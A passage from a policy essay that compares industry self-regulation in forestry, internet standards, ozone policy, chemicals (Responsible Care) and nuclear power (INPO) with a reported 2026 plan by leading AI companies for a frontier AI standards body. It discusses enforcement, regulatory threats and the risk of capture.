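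Enforcement was a particular weakness. In 2008, three managers at the FSC's accreditation company were responsible for about 8,000 certificates, or roughly 2,700 each. By 2011 there were still only three managers for more than 22,000 certificates, or roughly 7,300 each. The forest campaign group FERN withdrew from the FSC that year. The environmental chamber could use its veto to keep a rule in the standard, but this didn't supply inspectors to check compliance, and the veto became less useful when environmental groups left.

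Deforestation is a harsh test for the FSC, because farmers clear much of the tropical forest lost each year and have no interest in a label for wood. A scheme can improve the forests it certifies without much effect on total deforestation. But the criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treats a strict standard as proof that it worked.

### What AI bodies share with these cases

Frontier AI helpfully resembles the CFC industry in that a few companies make the most dangerous products. Governments also have scientific assessments of AI that they could use when revising limits. But there is no binding AI treaty with a simple number to adjust. Governments could measure CFCs in tonnes, whereas the computing power used to train a model is an unreliable guide to its dangers. CFC producers could also sell substitutes, while an AI developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing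 comparable to sell.

The EU has something closer to the adjustment rule. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above a certain amount of computing power, and the Commission can update that threshold without reopening the whole law. The Commission doesn't need the companies or every government to agree, though the European Parliament or a large enough majority of governments can object.

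Rough consensus would suit technical questions about AI better than questions about how much safety is worth. If a developer says that a test doesn't measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon, experts can examine the claim and explain why they accept or reject it. If the developer says that the test is too expensive, there may be no technical answer. A chair would then have to decide whether the added safety justifies the expense, and the developer could reasonably question the chair's authority to do so.

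The companies behind TLS also had different incentives from AI developers. A browser and a website must use compatible encryption to connect, so everyone benefited from a common standard. Helme credits much of the recent progress in web encryption to default settings at a few large providers. Those providers had their own reasons to want secure connections, and TLS 1.3 could succeed on the public web without the banks that disliked it. In frontier AI safety, the companies whose cooperation matters most are often the ones that a standard would burden. A standard for how AI agents identify themselves to websites would be more like TLS, because it would work only if both sides used the same format.

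An AI body could copy the FSC's chambers more easily, since that requires only a change to its constitution. Non-profits made up a majority of the Partnership on AI's members in 2020, but they had no comparable power to stop companies from weakening a text. A strict FSC-style body would also need customers who care about its label. Large retailers wanted certified wood partly because campaigners could protest outside their shops. Governments and big companies that buy AI systems could demand a safety certificate, but no AI label seems to have that kind of influence yet.

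### Looking only at successes

People study these cases because demanding terms survived, and that selection can make a decision rule look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 organisations adopt majority voting, 100 keep unanimity, and ten in each group end up with strict standards. The rule made no difference, but someone who examined only the ten successes with majority voting would find ten occasions when a majority outvoted a reluctant member, and might easily credit the rule.

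Failures under similar rules, such as Do Not Track, are therefore just as useful as successes. Another example is the slow start to talks on hydrofluorocarbons within the ozone treaty itself. Judge-Lord and colleagues' comparison of two forestry programmes in the same country is stronger evidence than a single success story, but two programmes are too few to separate the effect of the voting rule from the effects of other factors.

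A better study would follow all of one organisation's disputes, including forgotten ones. The IETF keeps public archives, so researchers could list every technical objection that a chair overrode and check whether the resulting standard was more or less secure. Simcoe used those archives to measure delay, and a similar study could measure stringency.

Organisations also choose their own rules, and participants are more willing to give up a veto when they expect to agree. Governments accepted binding adjustments to the ozone treaty when only a few chemicals were at stake and substitutes were on the way. A government that strongly opposed limits on AI would probably object to a clause allowing such adjustments as firmly as to the limits themselves. Supporters would then have to get the voting rule accepted before they could use it.

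## Sanctions and regulators behind industry bodies

Members with vetoes can still agree on a demanding text if the reluctant ones expect something worse without it. A government can create that expectation by threatening to legislate. Somebody also has to be able to punish companies that sign the text and do nothing, because otherwise the companies with the most to hide may have the best reason to sign.

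American chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities each set up a safety programme after a disaster damaged their industry's reputation. The nuclear programme had a powerful regulator behind it and is widely regarded as the more successful. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed a standards body for AI, but its founders have not yet explained what would happen to a company that ignored it.

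### How a threat changes what a company will accept

In the earlier testing example, A wants a 2 and the status quo is 1, so A accepts nothing above 3. Suppose parliament may impose an 8 if the talks fail, which is six points from what A wants. If A puts the chance of this at 20%, it expects failure to produce an outcome that is, on average, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 points from what it wants. A will then accept a text as high as 4.

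| A's estimate of the chance of a law at 8 | Most demanding text A will accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 60% | 6 |

The threat also makes the eager members, D and E, demand more. If they too put the chance of a law at 60%, they will refuse any text below 5.2, because they might do better by letting the talks fail.

A responds to how likely it thinks the government is to act, so a government can weaken its threat by what it says, as the European Commission did over common specifications. The threat may also disappear once the members publish a code, because legislators turn to other problems. A then has little reason to keep testing at 6, unless the code has its own penalties or the bill is still ready to pass.

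There is some evidence that companies respond to such threats. In a 2000 study, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members. They took a large membership as a sign that stricter laws were likely. Those groups may also have reduced emissions more directly, for example by embarrassing local factories, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fear of legislation.

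### Why careless companies join

Adverse selection occurs when an arrangement mainly attracts the participants that are worst for it. Suppose a safety label costs a company 2 in fees and paperwork, and is worth 4 to a company the public distrusts but only 1 to a company with a good reputation. Only the distrusted company will join. If auditors made every member install safeguards that would cost the distrusted company another 10, it would stay out. Customers would then learn something from the label, and careful companies might find it worth having.

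King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, distinguish this from moral hazard, where a company adopts a code but does not implement it. A code can also create what they call a smoke screen, because all its members look alike from outside. After an accident, a careless member can point to the code as evidence that it followed common practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, because companies' failure to regulate themselves often harms the whole industry.

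Other scholars expected industry codes to work without formal penalties. They thought executives might shame a laggard in a private meeting, staff might absorb new values, and companies might teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. King and Lenox tested these ideas in the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between companies. Nash studied environmental codes across several American industries and found that the codes emerged where citizens and government thought an industry was unsafe or couldn't be trusted.

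The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US chemical industry's main trade association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it compulsory for its members, who numbered about 180 by the late 1990s. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

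Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes, and a member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors can penalise each other.

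#### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox used a federal inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The 130 firms in the programme in 1990, and the 160 in it by 1996, owned roughly a third of the plants. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

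Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. They were more confident that the programme had not helped its members than that it had held them back. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

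The study is better evidence of moral hazard than of adverse selection. The association traces its origins to 1872 and imposed Responsible Care on existing members, so many dirty firms had joined before the safety programme existed. If the label had attracted polluters, firms that joined after 1990 should have looked worse than existing members, but King and Lenox found little difference.

#### Later studies

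Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger cover 1988 to 2001 and try to correct for firms choosing whether to take part. In the first, members' plants had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. In the second, however, the programme reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

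The industry replied to its critics by changing the programme. A representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In the middle of the decade, the association made outside certification of management systems a condition of membership. King has since written that his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise", citing a federal report, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

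It is less clear how much the certification reduced pollution. A certifier who checks a management system can approve a plant with excellent procedures and high emissions. Members also had to get certified at about the same time, so the effect of certification is hard to separate from other changes that affected large chemical firms in those years.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, and the country has had no nuclear accident since, according to Camacho's E&E News article *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

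INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. They visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A consultant told Camacho that this scrutiny goes "well beyond" what the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does. INPO shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting but doesn't publish them. At that meeting, an executive whose plant got a 4 faces peers whose own businesses might not survive an accident there.

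The executives also have financial reasons to care about each other's plants. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and INPO's ratings affect the premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the public's losses from an accident exceed the responsible plant's insurance. INPO is much less voluntary than it appears, since a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, according to Devanney, a commentator who is scathing about the NRC.

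In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success for self-regulation. But King and Lenox note that he also called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO helped to remove the management, but only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant for years. The NRC closed it in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's chief executive left in 1988.

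#### How good is the evidence?

Researchers know much less about INPO's effect than about Responsible Care's, because there was no group of non-members to compare with. The absence of another serious accident is weak evidence by itself, since American commercial reactors had had only one on that scale, Three Mile Island, before INPO existed. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained decades of experience. Rees's case study explains how the pressure worked but can't measure how much of the improvement came from INPO.

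Researchers may soon be able to compare INPO members with non-members, because some companies developing new reactors may not join. Camacho reports that several start-ups are reluctant, though TerraPower has already joined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. If others start operating without joining, INPO will lose its universal membership.

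The two industries also differed in ways unrelated to inspections or penalties. Rees noted that INPO dealt with fewer companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility could share a safety technique without losing customers to its neighbour. King and Lenox add that Responsible Care mainly protected a shared reputation, which a trade association can also improve with advertising. The comparison is consistent with the view that sanctions matter, but two industries are too few to show that sanctions caused the difference in results.

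### The standards body for frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan in July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA gets its authority from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Most firms that trade for the public have to be members, so a firm that FINRA expels usually loses its business.

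Hassabis proposed the following:

- A developer would qualify if its models passed certain capability benchmarks, whatever its country and whether or not it published its models' weights. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.
- The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry.
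- Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.
- The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had suggested something similar a month earlier. Outside auditors would check each year whether a company followed its own safety framework, and later whether it met common standards. They would let the company respond to their findings before finishing their report, then send it confidentially to the new body. Confidential reports might make staff more candid, as INPO's arrangement seems to, but they are useful only if somebody can act on a bad one.

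For a time, the US government looked likely to supply that power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a body under the SEC (Fortune, 2026, citing Bloomberg). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). But Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

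Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this name is tentative and that the federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced how it would enforce its standards.

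| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI body, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member? | The member itself | Teams that include staff from other plants | Certified outside auditors |
| Who sees the result? | The trade association | Other chief executives, and sometimes the regulator | Not announced |
| What can a failing member lose? | Membership, in theory | Affordable insurance and, through the regulator, its permission to operate | Not announced |
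| Is there a regulator behind it? | Not for the codes | Yes | No |

The AI body's checks would be better on paper than those of the early Responsible Care. But the body would lack the backing of a regulator, which is what makes FINRA effective. A developer that failed the tests could release its model anyway, and if the other members expelled it, it could still sell to the same customers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Joint Commitment as a path towards self-regulation, but that commitment has no known penalty either.

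Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix the problems it finds. Rubio-Licht (2026), who interviewed Bogen, argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that a developer whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it.

#### Keeping the threat alive

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a way to keep outside pressure on an industry body after it has written a code. Without that pressure, Thomas expects the body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The US federal energy regulator can order the organisation responsible for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a given subject but, according to Thomas, can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself.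 Thomas would give an AI regulator both powers, so that it could set a deadline and write its own rule if the industry's answer was too weak.

In the testing example, A would then face the threat of an 8 whenever the members revised the rules. The arrangement needs an act of Congress, but Thomas suggests the government could start by buying AI systems only from companies that comply with approved standards.

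The three companies' body would face some outside pressure even without a supervisor. By August 2026, three states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks, and Congress was considering several bills, according to ARI (2026), an American policy group. But those measures don't depend on what the new body does, and a company that expects the same law either way has no extra reason to accept a strict code.

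### The Brookings proposal

At a G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis called for a standards body led by the US. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the Washington research organisation Brookings, recommends that the governments accept the companies' offer with two changes. Civil society and governments should take part, with governments overseeing the process, and the results should be enforceable. Brookings also proposes extending the standards beyond technical matters to the companies' market behaviour, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power.

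Brookings gives two precedents. The G7 established the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which makes international finance harder for their banks. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974, although Brookings dates it to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. That crisis led to a later set of the committee's standards, known as Basel III.

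Both precedents are better evidence for enforcement than for wider membership. The members are governments, central banks and bank supervisors, and civil society has no vote in either body. Both bodies decide by consensus, but their standards have still had a large effect because somebody else imposes consequences on those who fall short. Governments have sometimes adopted the Basel standards late or in part, so even this enforcement depends on national politics.

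The comparison with AI is also imperfect because bank supervisors, not banks, negotiated Basel III. A body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be more like three large banks deciding how much capital banks must hold.

### Could the body entrench its founders?

The three founders could choose tests that they already run, which would cost them almost nothing but cost a newcomer a great deal. They could also influence which dangers count. Tech Policy Press makes this objection to Google's plan, which reserves the special regulator for national security risks from the most advanced models and leaves most other harms to existing law. The new body would do nothing for someone who lost a job offer because of a biased model.

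Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly meets the objection, since most start-ups would face no new costs. But the body would set the benchmarks for the exemption. Thomas would have the government supervisor set them instead, because existing members could profit from how they are set. He would also have member companies elect the industry's representatives on the board, instead of giving each company a seat, and have independent board members outnumber those representatives by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

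The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is less confident that a public majority would be enough, because the majority's members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. It compares an industry-funded evaluator with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which charged the companies whose debt they rated. It proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund decisions about what "safe" means. The three founders could adopt that idea voluntarily, but nobody could make them keep to it.

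### Could it displace a law?

Legislators might shelve a bill because the industry body exists. Hassabis wants the tests to become compulsory, but his plan depends on the government requiring them later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Defenders of an industry body also doubt that the agency would be any better. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas points out that presidents can now dismiss the leaders of agencies that used to be independent, but could not remove a private board. This is a serious argument against relying on an agency alone, but it doesn't justify an unsupervised industry body, because a board that the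 president can't remove may still depend on the companies that fund it.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett offer a more general defence. In their model, companies cut pollution voluntarily to discourage citizens from organising to demand a law. Citizens can still be better off, because they avoid the expense of campaigning and would still campaign if the voluntary cuts were too small. The defence works only if the public can see whether companies have made the cuts. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises because federal law required plants to report their emissions, but no comparable public record exists for the safety of AI models.

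Congress could reduce the risk of displacement by passing a law that takes effect on a fixed date unless the industry body has met certain conditions. The conditions could be that every frontier AI developer is a member, that outside auditors have tested every new model, and that no company has released a model that failed. A developer that wanted no rules would then gain nothing by keeping the body weak.
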